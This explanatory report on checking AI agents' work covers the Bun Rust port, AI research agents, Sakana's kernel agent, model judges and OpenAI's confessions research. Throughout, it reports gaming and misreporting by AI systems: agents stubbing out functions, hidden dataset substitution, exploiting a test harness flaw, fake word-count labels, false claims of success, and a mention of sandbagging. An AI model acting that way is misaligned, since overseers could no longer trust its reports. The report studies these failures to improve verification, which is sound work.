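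Lin tolerated broken commits for the sake of speed. When he required every commit to be correct, a typo or a changed function name could hold up the whole system. Workers abandoned their own tasks to fix it, and many tried to fix the same error at once. So he let small errors through and relied on other agents to repair them a few commits later. He reports that the error rate stayed low and stable, but gives no figures.

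This is a reasonable way to run work in progress. Lin concluded that it needs one more step, a final "green" branch where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it before release. The code that embedding-shapes downloaded had evidently not been through such a step. Lin also wrote that Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser, but his post invited readers to explore the code. Building a fresh copy on a clean machine would have exposed the errors before readers found them.

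### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig. In May 2026 he used up to 64 Claude agents at a time to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in the Zig version. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July, Sumner (2026) reported that the translation took 11 days and passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude. He disclosed both facts at the top of his post.

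#### The evidence that came with it

The tests were written in TypeScript, so the same suite could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks, and the totals for macOS and Windows were slightly smaller. Sumner identified the CI build in which all six platforms passed. He also reported that the port had skipped or deleted no tests, and that he had confirmed by hand that they were running. Without that report, the pass rate would be much weaker evidence, because an agent can make a failing suite pass by disabling the tests that fail.

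The agents had found a similar shortcut earlier in the port. When they were told to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had compile errors with stubs, placeholders that do none of the function's work. A verifier that only ran the compiler would have passed the stubbed code. Sumner told the agents reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and he says the behaviour stopped within hours.

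He also merged the port into the main code on 14 May without putting it in a numbered release, because he didn't yet trust it enough. When he published his post eight weeks later, ordinary users could still get the Rust version only as a preview.

#### The limits of the test suite

A passing test suite shows that the new version does what the tests require in the cases they cover. (A machine-checked proof can cover every case its statement describes, but nobody had one for Bun.) Sumner listed 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the port. His team had fixed all of them.

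One of them came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig evaluates the expression inside an assertion in every build, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` out of release builds, along with any work done inside it. In this case, the assertion added a file to the record that Bun uses to refresh a page while a developer edits it. Refreshing therefore broke for some projects in release builds, though it still worked in debug builds.

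Another regression came from unfinished work. The port used a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code had 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. Nobody had replaced it by the time of the merge. The smaller value cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. The tests evidently did not include a project that large.

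The day after Sumner's post, Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, replied with *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had missed so many in the Zig code. Kelley isn't neutral, since relations between the two projects had broken down long before the port, but his objection holds against any claim that the new code is free of bugs. However, a port only has to behave like the old program, and the inherited test suite is much better evidence of that, because it was written before the agents started and for another purpose.

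The word "unreviewed" is open to dispute. Sumner says two agents reviewed every line before it went in. He also says he read a lot of the code himself alongside the Zig original, but he doesn't claim any person read all of it.

Kelley also doubts that Rust caused the improvements that Sumner reports. Sumner credits a compiler technique called link-time optimisation with a speed gain of 2% to 5%, but Kelley says Zig has supported it for as long as Bun has existed. Bun also shrank from 94 MB to 76 MB on Windows, but by Sumner's own figures the initial rewrite saved only 3.8 MB of that. The rest came from later work, some of which Kelley thinks the team could have done in Zig. To separate the effect of Rust from that of the optimisations, someone would have to apply the same optimisations to the Zig version and measure again.

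#### What outsiders found

Within days of the merge, a user reported a memory-safety problem on Bun's public issue tracker. Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe`, which makes them, rather than the compiler, responsible for avoiding certain memory errors. Code without that mark is supposed to be free of those errors. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a short summary of the report, one function in the port let unmarked code keep a reference to memory that was no longer valid. The proposed fix was to mark the function as `unsafe`, which would warn callers of the risk but still leave them responsible for using the function correctly.

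Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 uses of `unsafe` a week after the merge. A use of `unsafe` isn't necessarily a bug, and many of these are calls to C or C++ libraries, which Rust's compiler can't check. But the compiler's memory-safety guarantee was the main reason for the port, and it doesn't cover the operations inside `unsafe` blocks. The test suite could not have filled this gap, because a function can pass every test and still permit a memory error when used in a way no test covers.

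Another outside check supported Sumner's claim that Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) did the check without Anthropic's help, by searching the text inside his own installed copy of Claude Code. He found the version number "Bun v1.4.0", although the latest numbered release was 1.3.14. A second search found the names of 563 Rust source files, from which he concluded that the claim was true.

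It is less certain that other teams could repeat the port. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely, the engineer who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, thinks they would need an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. They would also need a large budget, since Bun's port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Cursor's agents had specifications and reference screenshots, but no earlier version of their own browser to compare with, and Lin's January post contained no test results for the browser.

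### Research papers that leave out how the results came about

A research paper is harder to check than a browser that readers can compile or a test suite they can run, because it describes experiments they did not see. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can carry out machine-learning research from plan to finished paper. This was a controlled study, not a public scandal, but the risk is real because AI Scientist v2 had already produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

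The researchers invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth token". The AI system has to develop a method that learns to predict the labels.

#### Catching substituted data

To detect cheating, Luo and colleagues deliberately gave some of the test items the wrong label. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, even a method that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will agree with only the remaining ones:

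$$\text{expected best accuracy} = 1 - \eta$$

With 20% of the labels flipped, an honest result should be about 80% or lower, and with 30% flipped, about 70% or lower. A result well above these limits means the system either used the test labels or tested on something else. The researchers didn't tell the systems about the flipped labels.

Each system did 20 runs. AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five of its runs, and in three of those it reported 100% accuracy. Luo and colleagues read the code and found no sign that the system had trained on the test data. It had run the experiments, but on only part of the dataset it was given or on a new one it had made up, and the finished paper sometimes left this out.

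Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% accuracy ceiling only once, scoring 71% after testing on a subset. That margin could be due to chance, since a subset may happen to contain fewer wrong labels. In another run it created its own dataset, and the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, below the ceiling, so the substitution was detectable only from the code and logs, not from the accuracy figure. Neither paper disclosed what the system had done.

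#### Catching selective reporting

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train a method on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and keep the third (the test set) for one final measurement. If they try many versions on the test set and report the best, the result will look better than it should. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and the test set has 1,000 items. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 71.7% on average, purely by chance.

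Both systems run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to pick one to develop further or report. To find out which results affect that choice, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments with a clear order from best to worst on training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the test results, so the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that chose properly would have kept picking the same experiment.

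| Share of 200 selections | Original results | Test results reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory picks the best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory picks the worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist v2 picks the best on validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist v2 picks the worst on validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems were clearly choosing partly by test score, AI Scientist v2 much more so. The table shows that the bias is built into the selection step. It doesn't show how much the accuracy in an ordinary paper from these systems would be inflated, because test results in real experiments rarely run exactly opposite to validation results. The reported result can be misleading even if every sentence in the paper is true.

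Other choices looked more careless than self-serving. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. When the researchers offered it two equally valid accuracy measures, the order of the measures affected which ones it reported. AI Scientist v2 sometimes ignored both measures and reported one of its own. It also favoured easy datasets, but only when it could see how well earlier methods had supposedly done on them.

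#### What a checker needs to see

Luo and colleagues then asked whether an outside checker could find such faults. For each of four types of fault, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and gave them to a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge saw only the finished paper in one condition, and also saw the code and the logs of the whole run in the other.

With the paper alone, the judge was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. It passed 53% of the faulty projects and rejected 44% of the sound ones. With the code and logs, it was right 74% of the time, passing 22% of the faulty projects and rejecting 30% of the sound ones.

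Different faults require different evidence. A checker needs a log of every experiment, including those the paper leaves out, to find selective reporting, and the code that divides the data to find training on test data. The experiment supplied code and logs together, however, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The researchers also inserted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match, which may have made those faults easier to find than natural ones. Even with all the evidence, the judge rejected nearly a third of the sound projects, so a journal couldn't turn papers away on its verdict alone.

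Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code with any AI-produced paper. This would help only if the logs are complete, because a system that deleted its failed experiments, or never recorded them, would pass the same inspection.

The developers did not dispute the findings. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the findings were worth taking seriously and pointed out that such systems already come with disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who co-authored AI Scientist v2, said that its developers do not advocate publishing the output as it is.

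That is a fair description of how people should use these tools, but a disclaimer leaves the checking to the user. A user who reads only the finished paper is in roughly the same position as the judge that scored 51%. NDTV adds that researchers under pressure to publish may not check everything an agent does.

### Releases that had to be corrected

Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that led the work on AI Scientist v2, had to correct a claim about another of its systems. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes *kernels*, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. It reported that these kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard software. Within days, users on X ran some of the published kernels and did not get the reported speed-ups, and one kernel was about three times slower than the standard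 version.

Sakana's verifier tested each kernel for correctness and speed. But the agent produced kernels by trial and error, keeping whatever scored well, and it had found a flaw in how the test program handled memory that in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a way to cheat, credited the user who had identified the problem, tightened the tests and said it would revise its paper. It should have rerun the most surprising results with a different test program before announcing them, because a speed-up of 100 times over software that Nvidia's engineers have spent years tuning was a good reason to suspect the measurement.

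In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report without a simple check that its sources existed. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it, for about 440,000 Australian dollars, to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who knew the field, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

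A reference is also a completion claim, because the author is telling the reader that they have found a source and that it supports the point. Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have checked these references by looking them up. In October the department published a corrected version without the false references and the quotation. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model in preparing the report, though Deloitte did not publicly confirm that the model had caused the errors. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

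## Does the verifier have to be separate from the producer?

A verifier doesn't have to be a different model from the producer, but it does have to catch the errors that this producer makes. The share of all work that goes out with an error depends on two numbers:

$$P(\text{error released}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{verifier misses it} \mid \text{error})$$

The last term is the verifier's false positive rate, measured on this producer's errors. Suppose a producer gets 20% of its work wrong. If the verifier misses 30% of those errors, 6% of all work is released with an error. If the verifier shares the producer's blind spots and misses 60%, the figure is 12%. A false positive rate measured on some other model's mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on this producer's.

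The same reasoning applies to a second verifier. If two verifiers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, 9% of errors will get past both, and 1.8% of all work will go out with an error. But if the second misses 80% of what the first missed, the figure is 4.8%, not much better than the 6% with one verifier.

### Six kinds of separation

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, divides a reviewer's independence into four parts: the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the work, hasn't reviewed the work before, isn't subordinate to the producer, and is a different model. A release gate also depends on what the verifier can look at, what it compares the work with, and what happens when it rejects the work. The table lists six kinds of separation that a team can choose separately.

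| What the verifier has of its own | Error this can remove | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh context | Accepting a conclusion because the conversation has already argued for it | A misunderstanding that the same model would reach again |
| Instructions to look for faults | Ending the check as soon as the work looks finished | Faults that the verifier can't recognise |
| A different model | Mistakes that come from one model's training | Mistakes that many models share |
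| Access to the environment | Believing a report or log that is wrong | Problems in places the verifier doesn't look |
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Redefining "done" to fit the finished work | Needs that the criteria leave out |
| Authority to block release | Releasing work that failed its check | Faults that the verifier passes |

In the kettle example, a short program that looks up the refund in the payment system's records has its own access and a fixed criterion, and it needs no model. A model from another company that reads only the agent's closing message has a fresh context and different training, but it could still accept a false claim that the refund was made. Access may also explain why agents rarely reported false success in Advani's telecom runs, where the simulated user could check the system too. In Cursor's browser project, the automated builds lacked the authority to block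 changes, which went in even though the builds failed.

### A harness with separate agents and one model

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a harness for long coding tasks that separates the evaluator from the producer in every way listed in the table, except that both use the same model. The engineer had noticed that agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the producer critical of its own work.

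The *planner* expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in them would carry over into the code. The *generator* builds the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and the *evaluator* checks each sprint. In the first version, all three agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and passed work to one another as files.

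Before the generator writes any code for a sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to verify the result. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a contract that defines "done". These contracts were detailed, and one sprint had 27 criteria for a level editor. The generator can't later lower the standard to match what it has built. But the generator helps write that standard, so if both agents misread the specification in the same way, the contract will contain the misreading.

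When the sprint ends, the evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, using Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser. It also tests the server and the state of the database, then scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed account of the faults.

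#### Results and costs

The engineer gave the harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The engineer could play the game from the harness, although a character overlapped with the platform it had landed on and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

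The harness run cost over 20 times as much as the single-agent run. The better result can't be attributed to the evaluator alone, because the planner had also turned the request into a specification with 16 features, which the single agent never had. This is one engineer's account of a few builds, not a controlled trial, so it can't show how much each part of the harness contributed.

The evaluator also needed several rounds of tuning. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions to correct them. A separate role was therefore not enough to make the model strict, and much of the strictness came from the engineer's judgment. Even after tuning, the evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tried.

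With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator's check to the end of the build. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still found real gaps on harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. The evaluator couldn't judge the music, because Claude can't hear.

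### What a fresh session changes

The easiest way to separate the verifier from the producer is to open a new session with the same model. Song tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude found 28.3% of the planted errors on average when it reviewed the work in the session that had produced it, and 27.1% in a fresh session. A larger share of its findings in the fresh session matched a planted error (31.5%, compared with 26.2%), but the difference on a score that combines the two measures was not statistically significant.

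The comparison didn't isolate the effect of using a fresh session, because the same-session reviewer also had the original request, while the fresh one had only the finished work. The clearest evidence was against asking for a second review in the same session, which found only 22.7% of the errors and had a significantly worse combined score than a review in a fresh session.

A much larger experiment also suggests that a fresh session does little by itself to catch errors. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. Each request started a new conversation on the code left by the previous one, so any error remained unless the agent noticed it. Hidden tests checked the work on every request, but the agents didn't see the results. The agents completed 51% of the chains on average.

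In another version, whenever a request failed verification, the agent received one message saying so and had one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose to 59%. After one message, agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 30% without it. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help. The improvement came from information the agent lacked, even though the message didn't identify the fault.

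The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke by 3 to 9 percentage points. The message came from the project developers' own tests, which a team asking for a new feature won't have.

### Is a different model a better checker?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and science questions. Models judged their own answers, answers from others in the same family (such as different sizes of Qwen3), and answers from other families. To measure the benefit, the researchers imagined a solver that keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. Over many attempts, the share of accepted answers that are correct approaches the verifier's precision, so the improvement is:

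$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{accuracy of the solver}$$

In the invented table of 100 pieces of work at the start, precision was 84% and 70% of the work was good, so the gain would be 14 percentage points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. A verifier also accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's solutions resembled those it would have written.

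Having a model check its own work may also gain little because some models already check as they solve, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models did so in 1% to 2%.

The benefit was also larger for logic and mathematics problems than for factual questions, because anyone can check a completed Sudoku against the rules, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. A different model doesn't help with a fact that neither model knows. All the problems were short and had definite answers, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for current agents on long tasks.

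#### Favouring one's own work

A model may also grade its own work too generously, which researchers call *self-preference*. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that handle both images and text graded their own and one another's conversations. The researchers adjusted for how good each model's conversations were and how generous each judge was in general, and every model still favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average. The effect ranged from 0.5 to 12.9 points and was largest for the weakest model in the study.

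The judges differed far more in how generous they were overall, with about 32 points between the strictest and the most lenient. Replacing a strict model that judges its own work with a lenient outside judge could therefore weaken the check. A model might also overrate its own work because, when judging, it misses the same mistakes it made when producing the work. The adjusted scores can't distinguish this from a preference for its own style.

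Not every test finds the bias. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of nutrition questions in Indonesian, used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a comparison judge to check whether GPT-4o-mini favoured OpenAI's models. It found no statistically detectable preference, but only four of the 22 systems came from OpenAI, so the test could easily have missed a modest one.

#### Ability matters as well as difference

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as drafter and reviewer on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then submitted a final program, but could not run code. The table shows the share of programs that passed the hidden tests.

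| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained more from Claude's review than from its own, which is consistent with the results across model families. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed three failing programs and broke 13 working ones. Review by a different model helped only when the reviewer was also the stronger programmer. Even then, GPT-5.5 with Claude's review did no better than Claude alone, which cost about half as much per problem.

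The reviewers could do this damage because they could rewrite the draft. A verifier that can only pass or reject work may hold back a good program, but it can't break it. Letting a weaker reviewer reject work but not edit it therefore removes one risk of using that reviewer.

A model's own test scores don't show how well it will review another model's work either. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) compared two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were correct. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 errors and changed 66 correct answers to wrong ones, which left 813 correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 errors but changed 122 correct answers to wrong ones, which left 762 correct, 24 fewer than with no review.

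#### Reviewing code that looks finished

Cuadron and Gupta also asked whether models could replace the hidden tests. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 finished code changes, half of them wrong. The reviewers started in a fresh environment, had no information about the code's author, and could write and run their own tests.

The models judged the code correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. If a producer gets 20% of its work wrong and a verifier misses 77% of those errors, about 15% of all the work would be released with an error.

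This sample was hard because the incorrect changes in it were ones an agent had submitted as complete. It is also relevant to release gates, which mostly receive work the producer considers finished. By then the producer has usually fixed the errors it could find, and the rest are likely to be harder for other models to find too.

### Errors that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some questions probably have one especially tempting wrong option, which would explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a verifier that shares the producer's mistake will approve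 it.

Models from the same company shared slightly more wrong answers than models from different companies, but accuracy had a larger effect. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. A team that picks the two best models available may therefore get less independence than it expects.

Choosing a verifier from a different company also doesn't guarantee that it is independent of the producer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

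Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

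#### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer can still be useful when it shares some of the first one's errors. In Song's experiment, one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4's ability and not from combining two models.

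Song could not check the Claude reviews against the model's raw output and excluded one run because its origin was uncertain. A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) allows a direct estimate of the miss rate in the formula, with people as the first reviewers. It tested review agents on bugs in code changes. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and the other half were found only afterwards. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

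The agent missed 20.4% of the bugs that people caught and 35.8% of the bugs that people missed, which suggests that bugs that are hard for people are also harder for the model. If the two errors were independent, the rates would be about the same. The agent still adds a lot, since people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone and 71.9% for the agent alone. The 50% results from how the researchers built the benchmark, so it doesn't measure human skill.

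These catch rates look much better than the results of Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers, but the task was different. Here, an agent got credit if a bug appeared among its top five findings, and false alarms didn't lower the catch rate. A release gate that blocked every change with a finding would also block a lot of good work.

#### When two checkers agree

A team can't find shared errors by looking only at the cases where its checkers disagree. Bui and Mai compared two procedures for answering questions about 48 forecasts of electricity demand in Singapore. The procedures disagreed on five, and checking those five against the data showed that the two were equally accurate. But when the researchers recomputed all 48 answers, they found that each procedure was right on only eight, so at least 35 of the 43 answers the procedures agreed on were wrong.

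Checking the disagreements was enough to choose between the two procedures, but it didn't show that both were unreliable. A team can find that out only by checking a sample of the agreed answers against something other than a model, such as the source data.

### Training the producer to confess

A producer that reported its own failures truthfully would need less checking. The producer also has information that an outside verifier may lack, including its intermediate reasoning. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a *confession*, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

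A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. During training, a model that cheats on a task can keep the reward for cheating and get another for admitting it.

#### Why honesty might pay

A model could also learn to fool the second grader. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that, to prevent this, honesty only has to be the easier way to score well. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then scores higher on average. In the confession, however, the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the grader can check that admission more easily than it can search the whole answer for faults. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, and a false one only half the time, honesty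 scores higher on average.

OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the grader became less able to detect the failures during training. The same grader scored the model's confessions, which became more honest during training until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

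#### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI reports that, on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the average probability of the model breaking an instruction and then not confessing was 4.4%. As the company words it, this is a share of all answers, like the left-hand side of the formula above, not a share of the answers that broke an instruction. A model that never confessed would get the same result if it broke instructions in 4.4% of its answers, so readers also need the rate of misbehaviour to interpret the figure.

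Barak and colleagues later compared the same kind of confession before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on one test, which checks whether a model deliberately answers badly so that its developers won't consider it too capable to release. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

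The researchers also gave confessions to a *monitor*, a model that looks for problems in another model's behaviour. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the producer's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Some of those tests did not closely match what confessions report, because they asked what had influenced an answer, such as a hint, rather than whether the model had done something wrong. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says it used relatively little computation and data.

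#### Errors the producer did not notice

Almost all the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is an encouraging result about honesty, but it limits how useful confessions are as a check, because an agent that mistakenly believes its refund went through will honestly report that it did.

Suppose a producer gets 20% of its work wrong, notices 40% of those errors and always reports the ones it notices. It misses the other 60%, so 12% of all work goes out with an unreported error. That rate is no better than in the earlier example of a verifier with shared blind spots. More honesty training can't lower it unless the producer also gets better at noticing its errors.

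Unnoticed errors seem to be common in coding. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents treated a request as finished once their own tests passed, even though those tests barely lowered the chance of an error. An agent that misunderstands a request can write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test.

A confession that reports no problems is also hard to verify, because the grader has no admitted shortcut to look for and has to check the whole answer, which is the work the confession was meant to save. The fixed structure is another limit because, as Barak and colleagues note, a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

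Confessions work better for failures that the producer can see. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, for example, a truthful list of the unopened files would have told the user where to look.

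## Why do model judges accept false claims of success?

Teams often check an agent's work automatically by giving a model judge all or part of the trajectory and asking, for example, whether the agent completed the user's task. The judge needs no answer key, so a team can set one up quickly for almost any task. But much of what the judge reads is the agent's own account of its work. When researchers compared judges' verdicts with known results, the judges often accepted failed work. Confident wording misled them in some settings, but they also missed faults when there was no such wording.

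### Near-chance results on customer service

Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on a sample of the tau2-bench runs, with about 100 each of false successes, true successes and honest failures. Each judge said whether the task was complete and stated its confidence, and Advani converted these answers into a score for how likely the run was to have failed. The table gives the AUROC for separating false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is chance.

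| What the judge received | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trajectory | 0.478 | 0.576 |
| The trajectory without the closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 |
| The trajectory and a checklist to work through | 0.494 | 0.576 |
| Only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results | 0.479 | 0.605 |
| The trajectory and an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 |
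| The trajectory and the full task specification (three judges) | 0.528 | 0.632 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in every row. Each comparison had only about 200 runs, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. Advani also warned the judges that agents sometimes claim completion without acting, but still no result exceeded 0.65.

The last row is the most surprising. The specification listed the expected actions, which the agent never saw, so comparing that list with the tool calls should have exposed many of the failures. Yet the specification raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.632 and left Llama's unchanged. The text prepared for Advani's classifier cut each tool result to 300 characters. If the judges read the same text, they may have missed some evidence.

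Advani also gave three of the judges the call sequences from 200 AppWorld runs, without closing messages. The judges saw the type of each call and what it addressed, such as a request to read a shopping cart, but not the result. GPT-4o had the best AUROC, at 0.54. Sonnet scored 0.37, 0.29 when it also received the task, and 0.27 with a reminder that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change.

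This test can't show that judges fail, although Advani treats the result as further evidence that they do. All 200 runs had failed; half were false successes and half were honest failures. A perfect judge of completion would have called them all failures and scored about 0.5. Sonnet's low scores show only that it rated the honest failures as more clearly failed than the false successes, and more context strengthened that tendency.

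### How much confident wording explains

Advani attributes the judges' errors on tau2-bench to confident closing language. The best evidence comes from the failed runs, where the judges recognised failure mainly when the agent admitted it. A good judge should give false successes and honest failures about the same failure score, because the task failed in both. But for every judge and prompt, the honest failure got the higher score in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs (AUROC 0.18 to 0.30).

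Advani also reports that runs with confident phrases got failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs with admissions. This is weaker evidence, because the confident group appears to include real successes, which should get lower failure scores.

Honest failures differ from false successes in more than wording, since the agent may have met a refusal or handed the case over. To test the effect of wording alone, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures to report success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. For example, one message originally said that a refund needed manual approval, and the rewritten version said that the refund had gone through. The rewording changed the verdicts of both judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet, in about a quarter of the runs that had originally contained an explicit admission of failure (11 of 45 for each judge).

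The agent's wording explains only part of the problem. Four of the five judges improved without the closing message, but none scored above 0.64. With everything the agent wrote removed, the best score was 0.605. A likely reason the scores stay low is that many failures leave no visible error. If an agent cancels only one of the two bookings it was asked to cancel, every call in the log succeeds, and the judge has to notice the missing call.

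Model judges of web agents can repeat an agent's false claim of success or introduce one of their own. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 model judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim, although no filter was in place. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and reported that it had found the right box, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

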